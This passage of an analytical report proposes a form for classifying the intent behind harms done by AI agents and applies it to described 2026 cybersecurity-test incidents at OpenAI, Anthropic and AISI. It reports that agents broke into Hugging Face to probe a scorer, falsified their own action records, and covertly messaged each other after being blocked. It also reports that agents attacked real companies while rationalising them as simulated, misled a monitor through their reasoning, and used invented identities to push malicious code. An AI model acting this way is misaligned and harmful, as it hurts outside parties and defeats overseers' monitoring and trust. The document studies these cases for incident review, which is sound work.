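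The European Union's AI Act takes a similar approach. It defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Providers have between two and 15 days to report an incident, depending on the harm. If the three midnight jobs caused equally serious damage, the definition would apply equally to all three.

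Incident reports under California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, have no separate field for intent. Developers must give the date of a critical safety incident, explain why it qualifies, describe it briefly and state whether it involved internal use of the model. But the law defines one kind of incident partly by the model's purpose. It occurs when a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this behavior, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. To decide whether a false statement qualifies, someone has to work out whether the model made it to get past the monitoring or was simply wrong.

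The law's definition of catastrophic risk raises the same problem. It covers certain large-scale harms caused when a model acts without meaningful human oversight and does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. All four crimes normally require a particular state of mind, so a developer applying the definition has to find some equivalent for the model, which the law doesn't provide.

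METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* avoids much of this difficulty by grading behaviour. Its four tiers for overreach and deception are based on how much oversight would have been needed to catch or stop the agent. The lowest tier covers agents that stay within the bounds of the task, and the highest covers those that resist an active investigation or an attempt to shut them down. The tiers are useful for choosing safeguards, but they don't show whether an agent that got past a safeguard needed the resulting harm to reach its goal.

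### A proposed form

The following form is a proposal, not a published standard. It follows Hoffmann's suggestion to divide intent more finely, and gives each question its own field. Reviewers complete one form for each harmful event, because a single incident can include one harm that was a means to the agent's goal and several that were side effects.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| 1. Event | What the agent did and what followed, in neutral words, including failed attempts |
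| 2. Part in the agent's plan | End, means, constitutive of the means, foreseen side effect, known risk, unforeseen, habit or undetermined |
| 3. Beliefs about the facts | What the agent took to be true, and how likely it thought the harm was |
| 4. Beliefs about authorisation | Whether the agent thought it had permission, and from whom |
| 5. Discounted evidence | Warning signs that the agent explained away or avoided checking |
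| 6. Developer and operator | For each: what they wanted, what they knew about the risk and what they did about it |
| 7. Grade of evidence | Weak, moderate or strong, with separate grades for fields 2 and 3 |
| 8. Confidence | The reviewer's probability that the entry in field 2 is right |

Two entries in field 2 go beyond ends, means and side effects. "Known risk" is for an agent that didn't expect the harm but knew there was a substantial chance of it. Readers judge for themselves whether the agent was reckless. "Habit" is the class proposed earlier for harm selected by training.

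Beliefs about facts and beliefs about authorisation need separate fields because an agent can be right about one and wrong about the other. An agent may know it has reached another company's real server but wrongly believe the company agreed to a test. Another may think the server is a simulation but know that its instructions forbid touching it. Telling the first agent that the server is real would change nothing because it already knows, but telling the second might stop it.

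The grade describes the kind of evidence available, on the scale proposed earlier, while the confidence is a judgement about what that evidence shows. For example, ten reruns might provide strong evidence that an agent stops jobs only when it needs machines, but a reviewer might still be unsure whether it stopped them for that reason on the night in question.

### The order of the questions

A reviewer starts with field 1, then answers these questions to complete field 2:

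1. **Did the agent cause the event or try to?** If not, the event doesn't belong on this form. If the record doesn't settle it, enter "undetermined".
2. **Does the agent behave this way even when it has nothing to gain?** If reruns show that it does, enter "habit". Without reruns, assume for now that the behaviour served a plan, and don't grade the evidence for field 2 as strong.
3. **Was the event what the agent ultimately wanted?** If so, enter "end".
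4. **Did the plan need the event?** If the agent's behaviour shows Bratman's marks of intention, enter "means".
5. **Was the harm complete as soon as a step in the plan was, and did the agent know the facts that made that step harmful?** If both are true, enter "constitutive of the means".
6. **Did the agent expect the harm?** If so, enter "foreseen side effect". If it only knew of a substantial chance, enter "known risk".
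7. **Was the agent unaware of any substantial risk?** If so, enter "unforeseen", and specify mistake, ignorance or a slip in execution where possible.

The questions about purpose come before the one about expectation because an agent, like Ashton's sniper, can aim at something unlikely.

The fifth question covers what the agent knew because of cases like the deleted files, where the deletion was itself the harm but the agent didn't know whose folder it was. If a report classified that harm as "constitutive of the means", readers who treat such harm as intended would think the agent meant to destroy a colleague's work.

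If the reviewer can't answer a question from the record, they should enter "undetermined", list the remaining possibilities and continue with the other fields. An entry such as "undetermined: means or foreseen side effect" still rules out an accident. Entering "undetermined" is also more honest than defaulting to "unintentional" or "mundane error". Those defaults can keep false alarms out of a catalogue, but anyone who later counts the entries can't tell established accidents from cases with too little evidence.

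### The form applied to the midnight job

In this example, each log contains the agent's commands and its reasoning, and nobody has rerun the task. The confidence figures are illustrative.

| Field | Stopped job | Delayed job | Deleted files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | The agent ended another team's running job and took its machines | The agent ran at full load, and another team's job finished late | The agent deleted a folder, and another team lost its files |
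| Part in the plan | Means | Foreseen side effect | Unforeseen: mistake of fact |
| Beliefs about the facts | It knew that the job belonged to another team | It expected the other job to finish late | It took the folder for leftovers from its own attempts |
| Beliefs about authorisation | Undetermined: it had access to the command, but wrote nothing about permission | Undetermined: it wrote nothing about limits on load | It assumed that it could delete its own files |
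| Discounted evidence | None in the log | None: it noted the delay and went ahead | None in the log, which contains no check of the owner |
| Developer | Didn't want the stoppage; knowledge of the risk undetermined | Didn't want the delay; knowledge of the risk undetermined | Didn't want the loss; knowledge of the risk undetermined |
| Operator | Wanted the job done by midnight; gave the agent power to stop other teams' jobs | Wanted the job done by midnight; set no limit on load | Wanted the job done by midnight; allowed deletions without an ownership check |
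| Grade: plan, beliefs | Moderate, moderate | Weak, moderate | Weak, weak |
| Confidence | 90% | 80% | 75% |

The delayed job gets a weak grade because the agent's note, which openly mentions the delay, shows that the agent expected it but doesn't show that the agent could have reached its goal without it. Rerunning the task with no other team on the machines could raise the grade.

An alignment assessment can use the same fields, but evaluators usually have many runs of each task, so they should report how often each entry in field 2 applied. A model may threaten someone as a means in most runs and only take a known risk in others. In field 6, evaluators should record whether they designed the scenario to make harm tempting. Otherwise, a reader might mistake a result from a deliberately difficult test for the rate in ordinary use.

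### The case against recording intent

Ayres and Balkin warn that laws requiring intent could shield the use of AI from liability, which is a strong reason to leave the agent's intentions out of the law. They would treat AI programs as risky agents without intentions and judge the people behind them by objective standards, such as reasonable care.

If courts adopt this approach, field 2 will not decide who pays, and lawyers could misuse it to reopen the question of what the agent "really" wanted. But reasonable care depends on which risks people could foresee, and field 2 is evidence of that. If a company's reports describe three agents taking other teams' machines as a means to their goals, the company has good reason to expect a fourth to try, even after blocking the command the others used. A victim could use those reports to show that the company was careless without proving that any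 agent had a mind.

*How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that the law should act on agents more directly, because competent agents will refrain from harmful behaviour if it responds with sanctions that, on balance, impede their goals. Such sanctions might deter an agent that uses harm as a means or expects it as a side effect, but they couldn't deter one that doesn't know it is doing harm. A court or regulator using them would therefore need the information in field 3, whether or not it called that information intent.

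The most practical worry is that calling harm an "accident" will excuse developers. Readers tend to take the word to mean that nobody was at fault, and companies have an incentive to encourage that reading. The form reduces this risk by using "unforeseen" only to mean that the agent did not expect the harm, and by recording separately what the developer and operator knew. If an operator knew that its agents sometimes delete the wrong folder and changed nothing, field 2 would still contain "unforeseen", but field 6 would record the operator's part.

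The opposite label, that the agent acted deliberately, can excuse developers too, because it suggests a rogue machine and draws attention away from whoever gave the agent the means. Publishing fields 2 and 6 together would help with both problems, although a press release could still quote only one field.

A company may also slant its answers on the form, since it usually holds the logs and its own staff interpret them. If a regulator could fine it more heavily for harm that its agent used as a means, its reviewers would have a reason to classify the harm as a side effect. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) treats enforcement, the anonymity of reporters and what happens after a report as separate design choices, all of which would affect how candid the answers are. Regulators could require companies to keep the logs and let outside reviewers complete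 a sample of forms independently. Where no outsider can see the logs, readers should give little weight to an entry in field 2 that favors the company.

Some harms have no useful entry in field 2. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) warns that billions of agents could make rapid decisions that are harmless individually but destructive together. If such decisions caused a market to collapse, each agent's form might be marked "unforeseen", and collecting the forms wouldn't explain the collapse. Investigators would need to study how the agents interacted.

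Recording intent also takes time. Shaffer Shane and colleagues point out that an emergency response may need information within hours or even minutes, which is too little time to rerun an agent with one fact changed. A first report should therefore contain the event, the damage and whether the agent is still running, and the operator can fill in the remaining fields later. For a minor incident, the operator may reasonably decide that completing them isn't worth the effort.

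### Testing agreement between reviewers

Nobody has tested this form. A first test could give about 200 events, each with its log, to pairs of reviewers working independently, and measure agreement on each field. The entries in field 2 have no natural order, so the usual measure would be an unweighted kappa, which treats every disagreement as equally serious:

- kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

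Suppose two reviewers decide only whether each harm was unforeseen. They agree on 80% of events, and each labels 70% of them unforeseen. By chance alone they would agree on 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of events, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.52. With 200 events, the margin of error would be about ±0.13 at 95% confidence. With 50 events, it would be about ±0.26, too wide to distinguish fair agreement from good agreement.

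The sample should include many difficult cases, especially harms that might be either means or side effects. Researchers should examine where reviewers disagree. If one reviewer thinks the agent expected the harm and the other doesn't, they are reading the evidence differently, and better logs might help. If they agree on every answer but choose different entries, the problem is in the instructions. If reviewers confuse "foreseen side effect" with "known risk" as often as Shen and colleagues' participants confused knowledge with recklessness, it would be better to merge the two entries and rely on the probability in field 3.

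Reviewers may agree and still be wrong, since they may share a bias. Some of the logs should therefore come from agents whose plans the researchers already know, either because they programmed a simple agent to follow a set plan or because they have established what the agent needs through extensive reruns. This would also test field 8, since about 80% of the entries made with 80% confidence should be correct. For the remaining logs, researchers could ask reviewers to predict what the agent will do when the harm no longer helps it, then run the agent to check.

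## The categories applied to the incidents of July and August 2026

The incidents of July and August 2026 provide a first trial of the proposed form. OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) each published an account of cybersecurity tests in which AI agents attacked systems or people outside the test. All three ran the models without some of the safeguards included in released versions. The entries below use the form to classify each harmful event separately. These classifications are judgements, and the organisations did not choose them.

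### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI's agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent has to break into a target program by exploiting one specified flaw and retrieve a secret string, called a flag, as proof. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined the attack on Hugging Face.

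The evidence supports OpenAI's statement that it didn't intend any of this. But the agents broke into Hugging Face as a means to an end, although readers could easily take OpenAI's word "byproduct" to mean that the break-in was a side effect of something else they were doing. Wijk and colleagues had AI models analyse the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed an interest in the scorer, the program that would grade their work, and 89 in finding solutions or records of other attempts. (An agent could have several motives.) They broke in to look for this information. Agents whose first attempts at access failed also looked for ways round the problem, as we would expect from Bratman's marks of intention.

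Wijk and colleagues didn't have time to check these results closely, and they found that the models doing the analysis often adopted the point of view of the agents they were reading about. This could make an agent's motives sound more reasonable than they were, but it is less likely to explain the finding that agents were interested in the scorer in 97 cases out of 100.

The agents had already worked out what the flags were, but they broke into Hugging Face because they mistakenly believed that the scorer would check the record of their work and reject any flag they hadn't captured through the specified flaw. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had set up no such check, and the agents could have got full marks by submitting the flags they already knew. The break-in was still a means in the plan they followed. Their mistake was about how OpenAI would grade them, so it doesn't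 excuse what they did to Hugging Face.

Some agents wrote that they had no permission. One reasoned, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another recognised that the attack was out of scope but continued, writing, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." These agents were not mistaken about what was authorised. Others are harder to classify because they looked to fellow agents for permission. Twenty-five of the 100 joined at least partly because another agent had given them work. OpenAI had trained its models to collaborate in some settings, so an agent may have taken such an assignment as a legitimate instruction. Wijk and colleagues checked only 10 to 30 transcripts for signs that agents knew their behaviour was unwanted. They found many such signs, and no case in which an agent concluded that hacking Hugging Face was part of the task.

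Reading Hugging Face's private data immediately breached its confidentiality. For the agents that knew they had no permission, the breach falls under the category "constitutive of the means".

An outage a week earlier, on 4 July, needs a different entry: "undetermined: foreseen side effect, known risk or unforeseen". Heavy traffic from OpenAI's agents brought down an internal service that supplied them with software packages. The outage was a side effect of the traffic and can hardly have been a means, because the agents were also using the service to exchange messages and its failure got in their way. But nobody has established whether any agent expected it, and Wijk and colleagues saw only one transcript from before 6 July, when OpenAI replaced the service.

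Some agents also falsified parts of the records of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found small tests of this in about 7% of the transcripts. Where agents gave a reason, it was to fool the automated scorer rather than the people who might later read the records. Deceiving the scorer was therefore a means, while making the records less reliable for human investigators was a side effect that the agents may not have considered.

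OpenAI's entry on the form has to record both that it didn't want the breach and that it had evidence of the behaviour that led to it. OpenAI reports that one of its teams noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access around 26 May. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert that responders traced to ExploitGym agents, and the staff on call advised that the test didn't have to stop. The company accepts that some of these signals could have led to an earlier response.

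### Agents that held back

A few agents refused to do some kinds of harm. Wijk and colleagues describe one that recognised the attack as malicious and stayed out of it. Another realised that it could reboot or delete Hugging Face's machines and decided not to, though it kept using its unauthorised access. A third considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access. It asked the other agents for consent and dropped the idea when one vetoed it as social engineering, which means manipulating people to get past security.

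An agent that accepts one harmful means may still reject another. Deleting machines would probably not have helped the agent find information, so it lost little by refraining. The email is better evidence of restraint, because the agents had a use for that dataset.

Restraint was rare, however. In about 1,300 transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did. One reasoned that its task didn't include reporting exposed credentials.

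### OpenAI's figures and the predictions

If we classify a harm as a "means", we should expect the agent to look for another route when an operator blocks the first. Something like this happened in early July. After the outage, OpenAI blocked the weaknesses that agents had exploited and moved to a fresh copy of the package service, which erased the agents' messages. It let the tests restart on 7 July. By the next afternoon, agents had found a new way to leave one another messages.

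These were new runs, so no agent was restoring something it had lost. "Habit" is a possible entry, because the model behind most of the attack had gone through training while earlier message boards were in use, and OpenAI found that training had rewarded improvised communication and the probing of systems. But a fixed habit should appear whatever the task, and this behaviour was concentrated where agents had no honest way to succeed. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 (22%) have never been solved by any model, yet these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved. Training may well have made the agents quick to try a message board, but their written plans show what they were using it for.

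OpenAI also found that agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to join the message board. This is weaker evidence for any label, because an agent that works longer has more chances both to find a harmful means and to cause an accident.

The effect of prompts is the result that fits the predictions least well. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI replaced the lighter prompts it uses for research with the standing instructions and surrounding software of its coding product, Codex. With this change, a model's tendency to compromise outside infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall to less than 1% of its earlier level. The new instructions didn't make impossible tasks possible, so the need should have remained, and the agent might have been expected to keep looking for a harmful route.

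The July attack required both an impossible task and agents that gave little weight to staying within bounds. The Codex instructions encourage agents to stay within bounds, so the prediction that an agent will look for another route should apply only to an agent that is still willing to take one. The figure covers only attacks on infrastructure, so it doesn't rule out other kinds of cheating. OpenAI also changed the instructions and the software together, which makes it hard to know which of them mattered.

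Investigators can't easily rerun the attack to settle whether the break-in was a means, because OpenAI restricted access to the research model after the incident. Wijk and colleagues couldn't query it, and their evidence that the break-in was a means is moderate on the proposed scale.

### Anthropic's four incidents

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its own records and found four incidents, all in tests built by the same outside partner. Each agent had to capture a flag in a fictional scenario. Anthropic told the agents they had no internet access, but a configuration error gave them access, and they attacked real systems. The prompts set no limits on where the agents could look.

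| Model | What it did | What it took the target to be | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Downloaded and altered a company's user data | A real company taking part in the exercise | The company's system stopped responding |
| Internal research model | Broke into another organisation's system | Part of a replica of the internet | It recognised a real company and stopped |
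| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Took control of an outside machine and read one person's information | Part of the exercise | It used up its budget |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package and entered a company's database | Part of a simulated internet | The session timed out |

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, covered all of these except the one involving Opus 4.6. It described them as "closer to a harness and operational failure" than an alignment failure (the harness is the software around the model). The models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems were simulations.

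A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) added motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task as faults in the models themselves. In a fuller assessment in September, Anthropic called these biased reasoning, which means interpreting evidence selectively "in ways that favor justifying their actions", and recklessness, a tendency to keep trying to solve the task "even when this could lead to harm". Anthropic also withdrew its earlier account of what the models believed, because that account had relied only on what the models wrote.

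Neither continuing when harm is possible nor biased reasoning matches a legal category. A model can continue without noticing that harm is possible, but the Model Penal Code calls people reckless only if they consciously disregard a risk. Biased reasoning could describe someone who reads the evidence honestly but carelessly, or someone who avoids an unwelcome conclusion. To choose between mistake of fact, recklessness and wilful blindness, we need to know what each model believed and whether a different belief would have stopped it.

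Opus 4.7 is the easiest to classify. It wrote that it had reached a real website with real users, but it was mistaken about authorisation. It assumed that the company was part of the exercise because it could reach the site from the test network and the name was nearly the same as the fictional target's. Anthropic reran parts of the attack, adding one piece of information at a time.

| Information added | Runs in which the model acted against the company |
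|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A registration record showing that the business was years old | 67% |
| A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted | 23%, nearly all only reading data |
| A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

Evidence that the model had no permission made a large difference, but more evidence that the company was real made almost none, because the model already believed it was real.

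The mistake doesn't excuse Opus 4.7. When Anthropic inserted questions afterwards about what the system was, the model gave an average probability of 25% that it belonged to a real company with no connection to the exercise. Winning a practice exercise can't justify that large a risk of attacking an innocent company, so the model was reckless if it had the risk in mind when it acted. But the estimate comes from those later questions, and in reruns the model raised questions of ownership or permission only 1.5% of the time, so it may not have thought about the risk. In that case, it was negligent by any standard that expects an agent to check whose system it is attacking.

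Downloading the user records was a means, because the model was looking for a particular user's name. It also appears to have deleted a user's account, which would not obviously help it find a name. The deletion should stay "undetermined" until someone establishes what it was for.

When its assigned target shut down, **the internal research model** spent roughly 50,000 tokens (word fragments) testing whether the internet it could reach was real, and concluded that this internet was a replica. It interpreted 31% of its observations as signs of a real system. When Anthropic showed the same observations one at a time to separate copies of the model, the copies interpreted 66% that way. Because the model looked for evidence, a negligent mistake of fact fits better than wilful blindness.

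The model's later conduct also depended on whether it believed the situation was real. It stopped when it recognised a real company, which Anthropic took in July as an encouraging sign. But when Anthropic reran the model from that point, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of runs. Replacing the company's name with a fictitious one reduced that rate to zero, and starting the model's reasoning with a statement that the situation was real raised it to 100%.

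Anthropic also tested telling the model that it could end a broken task without penalty. The model then gave up every time within four turns of finding that its target was gone. When the test started later, while the model was deliberating about the internet, it gave up within ten turns 40% of the time. Permission to stop therefore helped, but it worked best before the model had looked for another way to continue.

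**The early version of Opus 4.6** tried to abandon the task on its own after accidentally making its target unreachable, but another configuration error prevented it from stopping. It tried seven more times during the run. In its reasoning, it treated the systems it attacked as part of the exercise 87% of the time and raised the possibility of an unrelated victim about 1% of the time, all around one point. Its beliefs are most likely a mistake of fact, though "known risk" may fit better at that point. Anthropic has made only a limited assessment of this incident.

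### Claude Mythos 5 and the simulated internet

Mythos 5 published its package in the public registry from which most Python software is installed, so that the fictional company would install it. Publishing the package was therefore a means. Fifteen real systems ran it, and Anthropic believes that all of them belonged to security firms that examine new packages. The plan didn't depend on these firms, so their exposure was a side effect. The model then used one firm's credentials to enter that firm's database, which changes the classification for that firm from side effect to means.

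The agent's beliefs are much harder to establish. Early in the run, it wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then decided that the internet was simulated, partly because the systems showed the year as 2026. It never tested this belief systematically. When security scanners installed the package, it took them for scripted characters in the exercise.

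Anthropic paused the run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after committing to the plan, the model acknowledged that they might in up to 88% of its answers. By the time it published the package, it almost never did.

In another experiment, Anthropic went back to the point where the model was about to commit and added signs that the registry was real. The model then wrote that the target might be real in about 88% of runs, up from 11%. Yet it continued with actions outside its test environment in roughly 45% of runs with or without those signs. If an honest mistake were the whole explanation, the model should have become more cautious as its doubts grew. At this stage, "known risk" is the best entry, and recklessness is a fair description of the conduct.

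The belief mattered to some extent. When Anthropic inserted a line that unambiguously identified the host as part of the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by that route. In 22% of runs, it looked for a simulated way to upload it instead.

For the later part of the run, when the model had almost stopped acknowledging a risk, the choice is between a negligent mistake and wilful blindness. Several findings point to wilful blindness:

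- Separate copies of the model, shown each result alone, judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. In its original reasoning, the model clearly did so for about 1%.
- It acknowledged possible harm in 27% of answers when told that no operator would read them, and in 13% otherwise.
- When it admitted some chance of harm and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases. It stopped or limited its actions in 7%.

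The difference between 79% and 1% is not conclusive evidence of motivated reasoning, because the separate copies hadn't seen the earlier part of the run, in which Anthropic told the model that it had no internet access. A model that relies on what its operator says has a legitimate reason to interpret a convincing website as a simulation. Researchers could test whether the goal of finishing the task distorted the model's judgement by keeping the whole context and telling the model that it had already completed the task. If it then recognised the real internet, that would be good evidence of motivated reasoning.

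Anthropic found no sign that the model was explicitly aware of being misleading. It also examined the model's internal activity at 234 actions where the reasoning called the environment simulated, and found a signal at 44 of them that the environment was real. But the detection tool can produce false results, and Anthropic regards the finding as inconclusive. Wilful blindness in the Supreme Court's sense requires deliberate action to avoid the truth, which nobody has shown here. The entry for this part of the run should be "undetermined: negligent mistake or wilful blindness".

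The model's written reasoning also affected the results of an automated monitor. When Anthropic later ran the monitor on the transcript with the reasoning included, it flagged only about 1% of the actions, because it relied on the claim that the internet was simulated. Without the reasoning, it flagged about 50%. An investigator could reduce the risk of being influenced in the same way by assessing the actions before reading the agent's explanation of them.

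The form should also record Anthropic's own decisions. Anthropic had trained a version of Mythos 5 on tasks designed to teach limits, such as accepting failure when a task is impossible. It left these tasks out of the final version, which employees found more usable, although Anthropic's tests showed a small decline in alignment. Anthropic now considers leaving them out a mistake that probably contributed to the model's behaviour.

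### The label of malfunction

The OECD runs a monitor that collects AI incidents and labels them automatically. Its entry on Anthropic's incidents, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul*, includes an AI-generated explanation that attributes the harm to a "malfunction (due to misconfiguration of test environments)". The OECD doesn't present these entries as its official view.

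The misconfiguration explains how the agents could reach real systems, but not why Opus 4.7 attacked a company it knew to be real or why Mythos 5 continued when its doubts increased. The label is close to Anthropic's position in July, before it had rerun the models with altered evidence. It does settle whether harm had occurred or was only possible, which is what the monitor was checking. But an engineer who relied on it would cut off internet access and leave the models unchanged.

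### AISI's 19 actions

Unlike Anthropic, AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access so that they could download tools. It ran cybersecurity challenges 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 actions beyond the scope of the test, in 10 of those runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (about 21%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. Most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained effort by a single agent, so they don't represent 19 independent decisions to exceed the test's scope.

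In that effort, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code accepted into a public software project. It invented several identities and used them to pressure the project's maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused.

AISI writes that nobody had instructed the agent to deceive and that deception "emerged as a by-product of pursuing the task". In the same sentence, it calls this "goal-directed deception". "By-product" is accurate in that the deception was not instructed, but it is misleading because the agent's plan required the maintainer to believe something false. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered taking on a new identity. It was trying to maintain the false belief, so the deception was a means to its goal.

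The software developer Simon Willison (2026) wrote that AISI had "accidentally attacked other companies". That is a fair description of AISI's role, since it did not want to attack anyone, but the agent's attack was not accidental.

AISI is uncertain when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world, or how far it believed that it was in a fictional test. If the agent took the maintainer for a fictional character, it did not know that it was deceiving a real person, but its plan was still to get code approved by deception. A reviewer could therefore enter "means" for the plan with high confidence and leave the agent's beliefs about the facts undetermined.

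The runs also provide a rough test of whether the agent needed to break the rules. In some, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the limits of the task, which fits the pattern in OpenAI's impossible tasks. But in others, the agent acted the same way even though it had the instructions it needed for the intended solution, so an impossible task can't be the whole explanation. The agent may have judged the harmful route easier or more likely to succeed, which would still make the harm a means, or training may have given it a habit of trying such routes. Rerunning the task with the answer already supplied could help separate these explanations.

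AISI had not told the agents to avoid contact with real people, and it had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. It accepts that it was too slow to reconsider the risk of open internet access as models became more capable.

### Cases the categories leave open

The form assumes that an agent has one set of beliefs at the time of an event. Mythos 5's answers changed sharply during its run of almost 1,900 actions, and not only because it saw new evidence. When a long run fills the model's working memory, software condenses the earlier part into a summary. After the second summary, the share of answers that acknowledged possible real-world harm rose from almost zero to about 40%. A reviewer can record what the model would have said before and after, but neither answer is clearly what "the agent" believed.

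The form also has no good entry for momentum, where a course of action becomes harder to interrupt as a run continues. Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 to interact only with systems named in its task. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came immediately before its next step, but 40% of the time when it had taken three turns since the reminder. The instruction was still in its context, and nothing suggests that the model needed the flag more by then. The category of habit doesn't fit, because it covers behaviour that training has fixed.

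The Hugging Face attack is also hard to classify by looking at a single agent's plan. Some agents risked or gave up the chance to finish their own tasks so that others could learn how the scorer worked. In the busiest hour, 21 of the 100 agents that joined the attack expressed a wish to help the group. If such an agent breaks into a server, the break-in is a means to a goal, but the goal may be another agent's success. An agent that carries out one narrow assignment may not know what the result is for. Reviewers would have to classify the group's plan as well as each agent's, and the form doesn't provide for that.

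Simulated replications can't resolve all of these cases. Anthropic built a test resembling its incidents and ran it 150 times. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after stating that the environment was simulated, which was true this time. The experiment shows that these two models will take harmful actions when they believe no real person can be hurt, but it doesn't show how carefully they would check that belief on the real internet.

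METR may be able to reduce the remaining doubts. In September, Anthropic announced an agreement that gives METR access to its staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, initially for eight weeks. AISI was also planning a review by METR. Better evidence about what the models believed could change several of the entries for Mythos 5, and Opus 4.7's logs may still show why the account was deleted.
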